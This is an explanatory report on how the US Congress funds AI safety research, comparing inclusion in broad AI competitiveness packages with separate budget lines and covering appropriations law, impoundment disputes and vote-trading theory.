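# Funding AI Safety Research Through Broad AI Competitiveness Laws or Through a Separate Budget Line

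## How Congress funds AI safety research

AI safety and assurance research is work on making AI systems reliable and controllable, and on testing whether they are. A researcher in the field might look for ways to keep a model from pursuing aims its developers never intended, or build a test of how much it helps someone plan a cyberattack. AI companies and private donors pay for much of this work. The US government also pays for some, mostly through three bodies whose main work is not AI safety.

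The government's AI testing center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) describes. By mid-October the center had been renamed CAISSI. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the staff's duties, which include helping to write voluntary guidelines, testing commercial models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and assessing foreign rivals' systems. Some of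 that work is safety research and some is closer to competitive intelligence, so money for the center does not necessarily fund safety research. The center's ties to NIST may also be weakening. In October 2026, Channel NewsAsia's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

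The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research through competitive grants. The Department of Energy runs national laboratories with very large computers and lends experts to a CAISI-led taskforce on AI's national security risks. Both agencies also fund much AI work besides safety research. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July 2026 hearing, lists NSF's request for AI as a single figure, $655.2 million, with no separate amount for safety.

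### From an authorization to a grant or a salary

Federal funding for AI safety research starts with an authorization, a law that creates a program and may set a spending limit for it but normally provides no money. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 are both authorizations, at least in the parts that concern NSF's yearly research budget. Actual funding can fall far below the limit, as it has for NSF. By the House Science Committee's figures, the CHIPS and Science Act authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2027. The administration requested about $4.0 billion for that year, and Congress had provided $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026. The legal scholar Gillian Metzger (2021), in *Taking Appropriations Seriously*, treats this as a habit of Congress, in which legislators leave the authorizing law alone but deny the money needed to fulfill its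 promises.

The president then sends Congress a budget request. The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30, and the request for fiscal year 2027 went to Congress in April 2026. The request has no legal force, but if it leaves out a program, someone in Congress has to add it back for the program to be funded. An agency's total can fall even as some of its programs grow. The administration asked for $853.9 million for NIST, less than half of the $1,847.1 million that Congress had provided for 2026. About two thirds of the drop came from removing one-time projects. The request still called for more AI work at NIST, including about $16 million extra for CAISI.

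An appropriation is the law that lets an agency spend money, and Congress usually passes twelve appropriations bills a year. One of them funds both NIST and NSF. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) lists the FBI, the federal prisons, the Census Bureau and NASA in the same bill. The administration requested $75.2 billion for the whole bill, of which CAISI would receive about one dollar in 2,800. A legislator could trim CAISI's share to help the prisons without breaking any rule, and might attract no notice. Congress could drop the money from the House bill, the Senate bill or the compromise between them.

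In early December 2026, the House and Senate were still some way from a compromise on appropriations for fiscal year 2027. The House had passed three of the twelve bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The bill that funds NIST and NSF was not among the three listed in Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). But Susan Collins, the chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, had released her version of it on November 12.

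After the president signs an appropriation, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, apportions the money by deciding how much an agency may commit and when. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) warns contractors and local governments that enactment alone does not guarantee immediate access to funds. The agency then draws up a spending plan that divides each account among its programs, and at this stage money meant for AI testing can go to other kinds of measurement instead.

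The agency's last step is to get the money to the people who will do the work. NIST usually does this by paying salaries, and the fiscal 2027 request would support 34 new AI positions there. NSF holds grant competitions. It estimates that under the requested budget it would fund 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent. Since August 2025, an executive order has also required a senior appointee to review discretionary awards. A safety proposal can therefore persuade its scientific reviewers and still fail for lack of money or political approval. The process ends when the agency obligates the money, which means legally committing it to a recipient or purpose. The agency loses any money it has not obligated by the expiry date.

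### How tightly Congress can reserve the money

Congress has several ways to hold an agency to a purpose, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The lump-sum account, which Congress funds for broad purposes and the agency divides itself, is the weakest of these. CAISI is a small program inside one such account, NIST's main research account, which held $1,249.2 million in fiscal year 2026. The executive branch also has some say in the account's internal divisions, because it proposes them in its budget requests. Past requests split the account into three parts, and the 2027 request splits it into seven new ones.

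Report language consists of the spending instructions in documents that accompany an appropriations bill, such as a committee report or the explanatory statement on the final deal. NSF depends heavily on these instructions. It has six accounts, and Congress usually gives direction about particular programs in the accompanying documents rather than in the law itself.

Congressional committee reports do little to bind an agency, as the Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) made clear. The Indian Health Service received a lump sum each year to care for American Indian and Alaska Native people. In 1978 it put about $292,000 of that into a pilot project for children with disabilities in the Southwest, run from its Albuquerque office. A staff of 11 to 16 made monthly visits to Indian communities and reservations. Congress knew about the project. Committee reports recorded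 a $300,000 increase to expand it nationwide, and in 1982 a House committee said it was pleased with the program's success, but no statute mentioned it. In August 1985, when the program was serving 426 children, the Service ended the clinical visits and reassigned the staff to a national effort.

Some of the children sued and won in two lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against them. Justice Souter wrote that a lump sum is meant to let an agency adapt to changing circumstances and meet its duties in the way it thinks best. Choosing between programs requires the agency's own expertise, so courts do not ordinarily review the choice. The years of friendly testimony and committee praise did not create a legal obligation either. Souter noted in passing that Congress knew how to impose one, since it had written other limits on the Service's money into the appropriations acts themselves,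 including a ban on certain building leases.

Critics of the decision include the legal scholar Matthew Lawrence, who argues that the Court itself invented the "tradition" of leaving such choices alone. But the decision remains the law, and it applies fairly directly to CAISI. If NIST moved money from model testing to other work that its statutes allow, a researcher who lost a job would have little basis for a legal challenge, and a committee report supporting the testing would not be enough. The main restraint on an agency that ignores such a report is that it must return to the same committee for funding the next year.

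Authorizations still matter somewhat here. The Indian Health Service won in part because its authorizing laws referred to health care only in general terms. A law requiring an agency to run a particular testing program would give the agency less freedom to end it, even if the law provided no money.

A sum written into the text of a law is stronger than report language because the agency cannot treat it as advice. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the large budget law of July 2025, provided the Energy Department with $150 million to prepare scientific data for use by AI systems. Congress can also write limits on "reprogramming", which means moving money within an account to purposes other than the ones Congress had in view, and which agencies may generally do. National Law Review's *District Court Stays Planned USDA Reorganization* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court in California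 halted a reorganization of the Agriculture Department because two appropriations laws forbade it. Both laws allowed the reorganization if the House and Senate appropriations committees agreed, but the court struck down that exception as unconstitutional. The ruling came early in the case, but it rested on statutory text, whereas the children in *Lincoln v. Vigil* had relied on committee reports.

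A separate account offers the most protection. Agencies can usually shift money within an account, but they generally need legal authority from Congress to move it between accounts. For example, Congress lets NSF transfer up to 10 percent into its operations account, and NSF has asked to raise that limit to 20 percent. A safety program with its own account would be fairly secure against an agency head who preferred something else, but it would also be easy to identify for anyone who wanted to abolish it.

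A "separate line" can be a figure in the law itself or in the tables and instructions that go with it. People often use the term without saying which they mean, but after *Lincoln v. Vigil* the difference may determine whether anyone can enforce the line.

### When the money stops, shrinks or never leaves

All of this assumes that Congress passes its spending bills on time and that the president spends the money they provide, neither of which has been a safe assumption lately.

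When appropriations bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, mostly at the previous year's level. The one in force in early December 2026 ends on December 11. OMB has already sent Congress a list of exceptions for another that would run to March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Under a stopgap, existing accounts and budget lines continue at the old rate. So do lump sums, which agencies remain as free as before to divide. New report language has to wait for the final bill. New accounts and new named sums also have to wait, unless Congress writes in an exception. The requested exceptions that Akin singled out were for a Moon mission, missile defense, and submarines.

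This gives the lump sum one advantage. CAISI does not receive its requested increase under a stopgap, but NIST can in principle find money for the center elsewhere in the same account. A program with its own small account has no other programs' money to draw on.

A rescission is a law that cancels money Congress has already appropriated. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president can propose one in a "special message" and freeze the funds for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. Senators cannot filibuster the resulting bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) notes that in July 2025 a president obtained a rescission law this way for the first time since 1992. The law canceled roughly $9 billion, including money for foreign aid and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting.

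Congress can later cut money for safety research, however it was reserved. If Congress cuts a lump sum, the agency normally chooses which programs lose money, and it might spare a safety program or cut it first. If Congress cuts a sum named for safety research or a separate safety account, the whole cut falls on the safety program. Report language doesn't protect a program from cuts to the larger account, because the money it describes is part of that account.

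An impoundment is the president's refusal to spend money that Congress has provided. The 1974 law allows temporary delays under conditions. The current dispute is over the "pocket rescission", in which the president sends the special message so late in the fiscal year that the money expires during the freeze. Ordinarily, the money gets spent if Congress does nothing. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) points out that under a pocket rescission, the money is lost if Congress does nothing. The libertarian institute approves of the cuts themselves but objects to the method.

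Whether the law permits this depends on one section, which says that money proposed for rescission "shall be made available for obligation unless" Congress cancels it within the 45 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, reads this as requiring the money to be released while there is still time to spend it. OMB answers that Congress expressly barred the president from extending an ordinary delay past the end of the fiscal year but did not do so for proposed rescissions. GAO's reading seems stronger, because OMB's turns a procedure for asking Congress to cancel money into a power to cancel it without an answer.

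The courts have not settled whether pocket rescissions are legal, and their one important intervention was about who may sue. In February 2025, nonprofit groups that receive foreign aid grants sued the administration for withholding the money. In late August, with the case still running, the administration tried to let about $4 billion of that aid lapse through a pocket rescission. A district judge ordered the government to spend it, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). The justices took the preliminary view that the government had made a sufficient showing that the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 bars the groups' suit. They did not explain why in their short order. The government had argued that such a suit would bypass the Comptroller General, who heads GAO and whom the act authorizes to sue. The justices also gave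 weight to the president's conduct of foreign affairs and stressed that their order was not a final ruling. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, cited the act's disclaimer that nothing in it affects "in any way the claims or defenses of any party" in impoundment cases. She added that the government had taken the same position a month earlier.

The administration did this again on September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, this time with about $810 million in domestic funds from 11 accounts. Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* names affected programs, including services for refugees, housing counseling and help for minority entrepreneurs, but none in AI. Four days later, GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) found that the president could not withhold the money past its expiration. The Comptroller General can sue,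 but only after waiting 25 days, and this money was due to expire in five. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) reports that states and others have filed suits. According to *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a sharp critic of the administration, no court has yet upheld the tactic on the merits.

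The measures that protect a safety research program from its own agency protect it much less from the White House. A separate account may even be the easiest to freeze, because OMB can withhold it without touching anything else, while freezing all of NIST's research money would anger many more people. How long the money stays available may matter as much as how precisely Congress labels it. A pocket rescission works only on funds about to expire, so NSF's main research account, whose money is available for two years, is exposed less often than an account that expires every September. Representative Brendan Boyle has proposed requiring OMB to release funds at least 90 days before they expire, and Akin expects the Democrats who will lead the appropriations committees from January 2027 to insist on some kind of limits.

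### Which bill, what protection, whose support

Arguments about funding safety research tend to mix three largely separate questions. The first is whether the provision goes in its own bill or in a package, meaning a bill that joins many provisions so that they pass or fail together. The second is how tightly the money is reserved, from a lump sum at the loosest to a separate account at the tightest. The third is who will defend the money when someone proposes a cut.

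| Program | Which bill | How the money is reserved | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department data for AI | Package (2025 budget law) | $150 million in the text of the law | The administration, for its own AI science program |
| CAISI | Package (the fiscal 2026 law joining three appropriations bills) | A share of NIST's lump-sum research account | The administration, which requested an increase |
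| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | Created in a trade and competitiveness package; funded yearly in appropriations laws | A $175 million line in the funding tables | Centers around the country have a stake; the administration wants to end it |
| A safety program authorized in its own bill (hypothetical) | Stand-alone | No money until a later appropriation | Could be anyone, or no one |

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST program that helps small manufacturers improve their production, is the most instructive example in the table. Congress created it in a broad package, the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, and it now has the kind of visible budget line that advocates of separate funding want. An AI safety program could likewise begin in a large AI law and get its own line later. The administration has listed the partnership for closure despite its budget line,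 so its survival depends on Congress.

The July 2025 rescission shows how much a program's defenders can matter on their own. The president had asked Congress to cancel foreign aid across many accounts. Lawmakers agreed to most of the cuts but kept full funding for PEPFAR, the US program against AIDS abroad, according to Chicago Crusader's *Trump administration asks Supreme Court to let it block $4B*. Budget law did not require them to spare the program.

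## The argument for putting safety research in a larger package

PEPFAR survived the 2025 cuts because enough lawmakers wanted to keep it. Safety research is newer and less familiar to most of Congress, and advocates of putting it in a large AI law would prefer that it did not have to depend on its own popularity. Their argument has four premises:

1. A bill for safety research alone would lack a majority, or would never get time for a vote.
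2. A package can join several minorities into a majority.
3. Lawmakers of both parties are readier to fund AI when they see it as a matter of national competitiveness.
4. Opponents find it harder to repeal a provision that sits inside a popular law.

All four are plausible, but they can conflict. If the competitiveness case wins enough votes for AI spending by itself, its backers no longer need votes from people who care about safety.

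### Floor time and majorities

The claim about time is the easiest to support. In the 1960s and 1970s, every two-year Congress enacted more than 650 laws. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, counts 300 to 400 in each of the Congresses of 2019–20 and 2021–22. But lawmakers folded more than 1,000 other bills into the laws of those two Congresses, and combining bills in this way is now the main way Congress legislates.

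Party leaders put bills into packages for reasons unrelated to safety research. Senate rules permit unlimited debate and let any member offer amendments on any topic, so opponents can use a standalone bill to force unwelcome votes. A London School of Economics article (2014) examines nearly four decades of Senate appropriations and finds that the majority party builds omnibus bills to protect itself from politically damaging votes and to get a budget passed. Leaders may therefore include safety research in a package or leave it out, depending on how much trouble it causes them.

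Safety research may not need a larger package to win a majority. The House passes many minor bills under a fast procedure that requires two thirds of those voting, and the Senate passes many by unanimous consent, with little or no debate. A modest research bill might pass that way, although a single senator could stop it. Whichever bill creates a program, its yearly money normally comes through an appropriations bill, which is already a package. The choice between a large AI law and a separate bill therefore mostly affects how the program begins.

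### Trading votes

Suppose Congress consists of three equal blocs, A, B and C, and each votes for whatever leaves it better off. Safety research is worth 6 points to A, but B and C would rather keep the money, so each counts the program as a loss of 1 point. Computing power for researchers is worth 6 points to B and is a loss of 1 point for each of the other two.

| What Congress votes on | A | B | C | Result |
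|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research alone | +6 | −1 | −1 | Fails |
| Computing alone | −1 | +6 | −1 | Fails |
| Both in one bill | +5 | +5 | −2 | Passes |
| Computing alone, once C likes it | −1 | +6 | +1 | Passes |
| Both, plus a rider worth −7, +1 and +4 | −2 | +6 | +2 | Passes |

Each program loses two blocs to one when voted on separately. If A and B put both programs in one bill, they each gain 6 points and give up 1, and the bill passes over C's opposition.

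The usual defense of such deals is that majority rule ignores how strongly voters care. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017) summarizes a conjecture by earlier economists and political scientists that a market for votes could help, because people who care more about a decision could buy more influence over it and compensate the others. In Congress, members usually trade votes for other votes instead of money. In the example, safety research has a combined value of 4 points to the three blocs, so Congress loses that value if it rejects the research because two blocs mildly dislike it.

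The deal between A and B is fragile, however. Once both programs are in one bill, B and C would each do better by removing safety research. B would gain 6 points instead of 5, and C would lose 1 instead of 2. A and C would then vote down the computing-only bill, since both prefer no bill. But A and B prefer the original package to no bill, so a majority would bring it back, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

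Koehler (1975) proved in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* that the preferences that make vote trading possible are the same ones that make majorities cycle, so the circle here doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The package therefore holds only if B keeps its word or if the rules force a single yes-or-no vote on the whole bill. House leaders can arrange such a vote with a "closed rule", which bars floor amendments, but Senate leaders have a harder time. Either way, the backers of safety research rely on the people who control the procedure.

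The bargain also depends on C remaining mildly opposed to computing. Suppose C comes to see computing as part of a contest with China, and its value to C rises from −1 to +1. B and C can now pass computing without A, while safety research still fails on its own. B would get 5 points from the old bargain but 6 from passing computing without safety research, so it does better by dropping the bargain. This is the main tension in the case for a package, since a strong competitiveness argument makes the bill easier to pass but also makes safety research easier to leave out.

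A package can also pass in a form that its original supporters regret. Suppose a rider, meaning an extra provision attached to a bill, is worth −7 to A, +1 to B and +4 to C. B and C will vote to add it and then pass the larger bill over the opposition of A, the backers of safety research, who end up 2 points worse off than with no bill. Withdrawing the safety research wouldn't help A, because B and C would still pass the rest, and A would then lose 8 points. In AI legislation, the closest real example of such a rider is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter.

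Trading also hurts members outside the deal, such as C, who loses 2 points in the original deal. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) showed formally that trades help the traders but can hurt everyone else. More surprisingly, they showed that if all the members trade, they can all end up worse off.

A variation on the example shows how this could happen. Suppose each program is worth +3 to the bloc that wants it and −2 to each of the others. A and B trade votes on one program apiece, and each comes out 1 point ahead while C loses 4. A and C do the same with two more programs, and so do B and C. Each bloc has now gained 1 point twice and lost 4 once, so it is 2 points worse off than if nobody had traded. A bloc that refused to trade would do even worse, because the other two would still trade and it would lose 4 points without gaining any. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*,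 Uslaner and Davis (1975) found that the paradox holds even when decisions must be unanimous.

The paradox arises only when programs harm the other blocs more than they benefit their backers. With the earlier values of +6, −1 and −1, the same round of trades would leave every bloc 8 points ahead. So if safety research is as valuable as its supporters believe, Riker and Brams's result is not an argument against trading votes for it, though it is an argument against a Congress that builds most of its laws by trading. Riker and Brams thought that occasional trades were probably good for society but worried about systematic ones. Judging by the Niskanen Center's figures, Congress seems to have moved a long way toward systematic trading.

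### What omnibus bills have carried

In *Hitching a Ride*, the political scientist Glen Krutz (2001) looked in the records of Congress for evidence of whether packages rescue programs that would otherwise fail. He identified 242 omnibus bills from 1949 to 1994, using minimum thresholds for length and range of policy areas. He then took 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994, judging by their coverage in the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, and traced which ones leaders had attached to an omnibus bill.

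About 16 percent of the bills were part of a larger package. Of those, 98 percent became law, compared with 28 percent of the standalone bills.

The gap makes packages look more powerful than they are, because leaders choose what to attach. Krutz found that leaders favored their own party's agenda, bills sponsored by members of the majority, and measures the president wanted. A tenth of the attachments were regular appropriations bills, which Congress has to pass in some form. Many of the attached bills would presumably have become law on their own.

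But leaders also included bills that faced opposition. Krutz estimated how much each feature of a bill affected its chance of being included in a package, with the other features held constant. For a bill that would otherwise have had an even chance, opposition within Congress raised the chance to about 80 percent, and opposition from the president raised it to about 89 percent. This is fairly good evidence for the premise that packages carry measures that would struggle to pass alone.

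In 1981, House leaders, the Banking Committee and President Reagan all wanted to fund four international development banks, but the program was unpopular and several earlier attempts had failed. The leaders put the money into that year's budget reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that senators cannot filibuster, and it passed easily. Safety research could benefit in the same way, but only if someone with comparable influence asked for it.

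Krutz also found that more prominent bills were much less likely to be included in an omnibus. He measured prominence by the length of a bill's coverage in the almanac, and an increase of one standard deviation cut an even chance of inclusion to about 6 percent. He attributes this to leaders' fear that members will revolt, or the president will use the veto, if a package contains a major change. He concludes that omnibus bills suit "midlevel" policy change. A few tens of millions of dollars for model testing would fit that description, but a new regulator with power to block AI systems probably would not.

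Putting a bill in a larger package also helps it avoid disputes between committees. In 1982, an airport development program would have had to pass through nine House and Senate committees, but Senate leaders avoided most of them by attaching it to a tax bill. Krutz estimates that a bill with an otherwise even chance of being attached to a package had about an 86 percent chance if hearings in its policy area were spread across unusually many committees. Health policy was the extreme case and accounted for 66 of the 511 attachments.

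Packaging looks less promising for science. Space, science and technology supplied only 14 attachments, and a few committees held most of the hearings. On a scale where 100 means that one committee held every hearing, science scored 40 in the House and health scored 13. A package helps less when one committee can already move a bill. Committees also keep much of their power over what goes into a modern spending package, so a safety provision that the responsible committee dislikes may not get in.

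Krutz found that divided government raised the chance of being attached to a larger package to about 67 percent for a bill that would otherwise have had an even chance. If that pattern still holds, conditions for packaging will improve in January 2027, when a Republican president will face Democratic leaders on the appropriations committees. But his data on attachments end in 1994, and Congress has become more partisan since.

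Krutz also found that greater use of omnibus bills was associated with more major legislation across the 23 Congresses from 1949 to 1994, after controlling for divided government and budget deficits. This supports the claim that packaging helps Congress legislate. But he measured success by whether a bill became law, so his results can't show whether any one program received money.

### The competitiveness frame

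Supporters of a large AI law usually present it as a way to keep the United States ahead of China. They hope that lawmakers who would disagree about AI safety will back a law with that goal, and that safety research can be funded as part of it.

Some evidence comes from a review by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, of AI provisions in the fiscal 2024 appropriations bills. It lists 65 in the Senate's bills and 44 in the House's, across 11 spending bills on subjects from farming to foreign aid. Both chambers justified the spending in terms of American leadership and competitiveness, which the group says "tends to avoid partisan divisions". Both wanted more AI research, though the Republican-controlled House was more hawkish about China and the Democratic-controlled Senate was more specific about what agencies should do.

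The review covers proposals up to November 2023, before Congress had set final amounts, and it has no comparison group. Lawmakers might have agreed just as readily to the same research under another description, since small technical items in a spending bill seldom cause partisan fights.

A more serious difficulty is that very little of the money on the list was for safety and assurance research. Framing AI funding as a matter of competitiveness may well have helped AI in general while doing little for safety. The nearest items were $15 million in the House bill for NIST's work on AI standards and a framework for managing AI risks, and up to $20 million for NSF research on explaining how AI systems reach their results. The Senate committee encouraged NSF to study AI transparency and told NIST to continue its work on standards, but the review lists no sum for either. By comparison, the House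 bills included $21 million for autonomous surveillance towers at the border, and the Senate proposed $135 million for AI research across the Energy Department's Office of Science. Other provisions covered robotic milking, dredging and the detection of food stamp fraud.

Most of these provisions were also non-binding language in committee reports, which both parties agree to more easily than a binding funding amount.

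Presenting safety research as a form of competitiveness could also change the research. If lawmakers fund CAISI to help the country compete, they can reasonably ask it to spend more time assessing foreign rivals' systems and less testing for dangers. They may also be suspicious of any test that could delay an American company's product. An advocate who has argued for the funding on those grounds will find it awkward to object.

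An uncontroversial provision can still fail if its package does. The House's agriculture spending bill for fiscal 2024 came with instructions encouraging support for AI research institutes and the use of AI to check food labels, but the House voted the bill down in September 2023. The Senate passed its version, which came with the same encouragement, five weeks later.

### The general budget as a tie-in sale

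A package that passes may still give safety research very little. *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes*, by the economist James Buchanan (1963), helps explain how much each service gets by comparing a community that pays for each public service with its own tax to one that pays for them all from a general budget. Buchanan treated the general budget as a tie-in sale, in which a customer has to buy one good to get another.

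A separate budget line for AI safety would have no tax of its own, so the model applies only by analogy. But in both the model and the AI safety case, separate funding lets voters choose how much of each service they want, while a general budget lets them choose only the total size of a bundle whose mix someone else decides.

Buchanan simplified a good deal to get a clear answer. He assumed that the voter knows the mix in advance, pays a constant price for each unit of a service, and spends so little of total income on these services that the effect on overall wealth can be ignored. *Earmarked Taxation* (Bös, 1999) summarizes the model as one in which a budget authority sets the shares and the median voter, whose preference decides a majority vote, then sets the total.

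Buchanan later worked through a numerical version with two services, fire protection and police. If his voter could choose spending on each service separately, the voter would spend $16 on fire protection and $24 on police, a split of 40 to 60. The voter's demand for police is inelastic, meaning the amount wanted changes little with the price, while demand for fire protection is elastic, so the amount wanted changes a lot.

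| Share of the budget for fire protection | Total the voter approves | Fire protection | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $31 | $6 | $25 |
| 40% (the voter's own choice) | $40 | $16 | $24 |
| 60% | $48 | $29 | $19 |
| 70% | $47 | $33 | $14 |
| 90% | $28 | $25 | $3 |

If the budget authority gives fire protection 60 percent of the budget, each dollar buys less policing than the voter would like, but the voter still wants police badly enough to approve a larger budget. Spending on fire protection, which the voter wants less, nearly doubles, while spending on police falls by about a fifth. In effect, the supporters of fire protection benefit from how much the voter values police.

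They can push the share too high. At 90 percent, the bundle is such a poor deal that the voter cuts the total sharply, and fire protection gets less than it did at 70 percent. The tie-in also helps police much less. Raising their share of the budget from 60 to 80 percent adds only $1 to their funding and takes $10 from fire protection. Buchanan therefore predicted that supporters of a service with elastic demand would push for a general budget, while supporters of a service with inelastic demand would prefer separate accounts.

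How this applies to AI depends on how lawmakers' support for safety research would respond to its price. They may be determined to fund computing and willing to fund far more safety research if it seemed cheap. Safety research would then be like fire protection in the example, and a package could raise its funding well beyond what Congress would choose in a separate vote. Or they may want one modest testing center and little more at any price, in which case a generous share of a package would add almost nothing. The second possibility seems at least as likely, given how small the safety items in the fiscal 2024 bills were, but small sums are weak evidence of how lawmakers would respond to a lower price.

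A favorable pattern of demand helps only if the budget authority also sets a favorable mix. If it gives fire protection 20 percent of the package, fire protection gets $6 instead of $16. Advocates who put safety research into a lump-sum account such as the one that funds CAISI are relying on NIST, and the White House that directs it, to make that research a priority.

Buchanan regarded this as a distortion, since the voter would be happier choosing each service separately. Someone who thinks Congress undervalues safety research may see that distortion as the reason to use a package. This position is coherent, but the case for packaging then depends on judging lawmakers' own preferences to be mistaken.

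Other economists have disputed Buchanan's contrast between the two systems. Bös points out that traditional public finance reached the opposite conclusion by assuming a single planner who decides both taxes and spending. Such a planner does best with the fewest constraints, and dedicated taxes add constraints. Bös also objects that Buchanan has the median voter make every decision under separate funding, although some agency must organize the vote and will have its own interest in the result. *The broken bridge of public finance*, a *Public Choice* article whose main case is taxes on sugary drinks, adds that governments often use a dedicated tax as cover for moving money to unrelated purposes. Separate funding may therefore be less separate than in Buchanan's model, and closer to a general budget.

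### Safety from repeal

The remaining premise is that a larger package can protect safety research after the law passes. A president or new majority that dislikes the research would have to reopen a law full of provisions that other people want, and might decide that the fight wasn't worth it.

Packages have protected programs in this way. Reagan had long wanted to abolish the Small Business Administration and threatened to veto a bill to renew it. Congressional leaders put a multiyear renewal into an omnibus bill that contained other things he favored, and he signed it. Another omnibus law of the period, the Consolidated Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act (COBRA), required employers to let departing workers keep their group health insurance for up to 18 months. The provision has lasted, and Americans still call the coverage COBRA.

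But COBRA is a rule for employers and needs no yearly appropriation. A research program does, so its opponents can usually deny it money instead of repealing the law behind it. Packages can also hurt a program. Lawmakers who disliked some of the cuts in the July 2025 rescission law had to weigh them against the rest of the package.

A provision that passes because few members notice it may be easier to cut later. In Krutz's account, attachments succeed partly because members pay attention to the main part of an omnibus bill and seldom know the details of the rest. When someone asked Senator Robert Byrd in 1998 what was in a huge spending package, he replied, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity." Members who never noticed the safety research in a package have little reason to defend it when the appropriations committee looks for savings a year later. A separate bill is less likely to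 reach a vote and more likely to fail if it does, but its supporters will have publicly supported the research itself.

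## What the large packages authorized and what they paid

Since 2020, Congress has twice included AI safety research in a large competitiveness law: the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. In 2024, four senators proposed a far bigger package, and Canada's government announced its own. All four packages included safety in some form, but the two American laws mostly just authorized the work if funding became available.

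### The National AI Initiative Act of 2020

House members introduced the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020) as a stand-alone bill in March 2020. It became law nine months later as one division of the annual defense authorization act. Inside Global Tech (2021) traces the act's NIST provisions to several AI bills from the same Congress, including a Senate version of the initiative and a separate research bill.

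President Trump vetoed the defense bill over matters unrelated to AI, and Congress completed its override on January 1, 2021. Including the AI provisions in the bill exposed them to that veto, but the bill also had the two-thirds majority needed to override it.

The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) lists continued American leadership in AI research as its first purpose and leading the world in developing and using "trustworthy" AI as its second. Most of the act's safety content depends on the word "trustworthy," which the act leaves NIST to define. It names twelve properties for NIST to cover, including privacy, fairness, explainability and safety. A grant to protect patients' medical data could therefore count as trustworthy AI research just as easily as a grant to keep a model under human control.

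The act also told NSF to set up a network of AI research institutes, "subject to the availability of funds". Awards last five years and can be renewed. An institute can work on a challenge that cuts across sectors, such as trustworthiness or foundational science, or on a single sector, such as health or farming. A single-sector institute must include a component on ethical, societal, safety and security implications, but the act sets no minimum for this component, so a crop science institute could meet the requirement with one ethicist and a workshop. In 2023 NSF and NIST funded an institute for trustworthy AI, led by the University of Maryland, with $20 million. This is about the closest anyone can come to tracing money from the act to safety research, and much of the institute's work concerns public participation and trust.

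The most precise safety language in U.S. Congress' *National AI Initiative Act* is in the part on NIST. Under that part, NIST "may" do measurement research on the "safety and robustness" of AI systems, including assurance, verification, control and resistance to attack, which is a fair description of the field. The act uses "shall" for a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST had two years to develop with other agencies and companies. The choice of verb matters after *Lincoln v. Vigil*, because NIST could drop the optional research without violating the act.

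| Agency | Authorized, fiscal 2021–2025 | Safety content |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | $4,796 million | Research that contributes to trustworthy AI, alongside other AI research and education |
| Energy Department | $1,150 million | Safety and robustness, as part of one of seven research topics |
| NIST | $391 million | A risk framework (required) and safety measurement research (optional) |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | $10 million (2021 only) | None specified |

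The four sums come to about $6.3 billion. NIST, the agency with the most safety content, has about 6 percent of it.

The act provided no money, though DLT's *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2021), a technology vendor's article for government customers, described it as providing a total of nearly $6.5 billion. The act's first-year figures could not guide fiscal 2021 spending because that year's appropriations law was enacted on December 27, five days before the override.

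Later spending fell short of the act's figures wherever the two can be compared. For fiscal 2024, the act authorized $1,005 million for AI at NSF, but NSF planned to spend about $636 million, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The gap of more than a third is approximate because NSF may define AI research differently from the act. For the Energy Department, the closest available figure is the $135 million the Senate proposed for AI research in the Office of Science that year. The act authorized $245 million for the whole department.

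NIST's AI funding also fell short. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports $55 million for the agency's AI research in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million to expand CAISI. Five years after the act, that was still less than the $64 million authorized for the first year.

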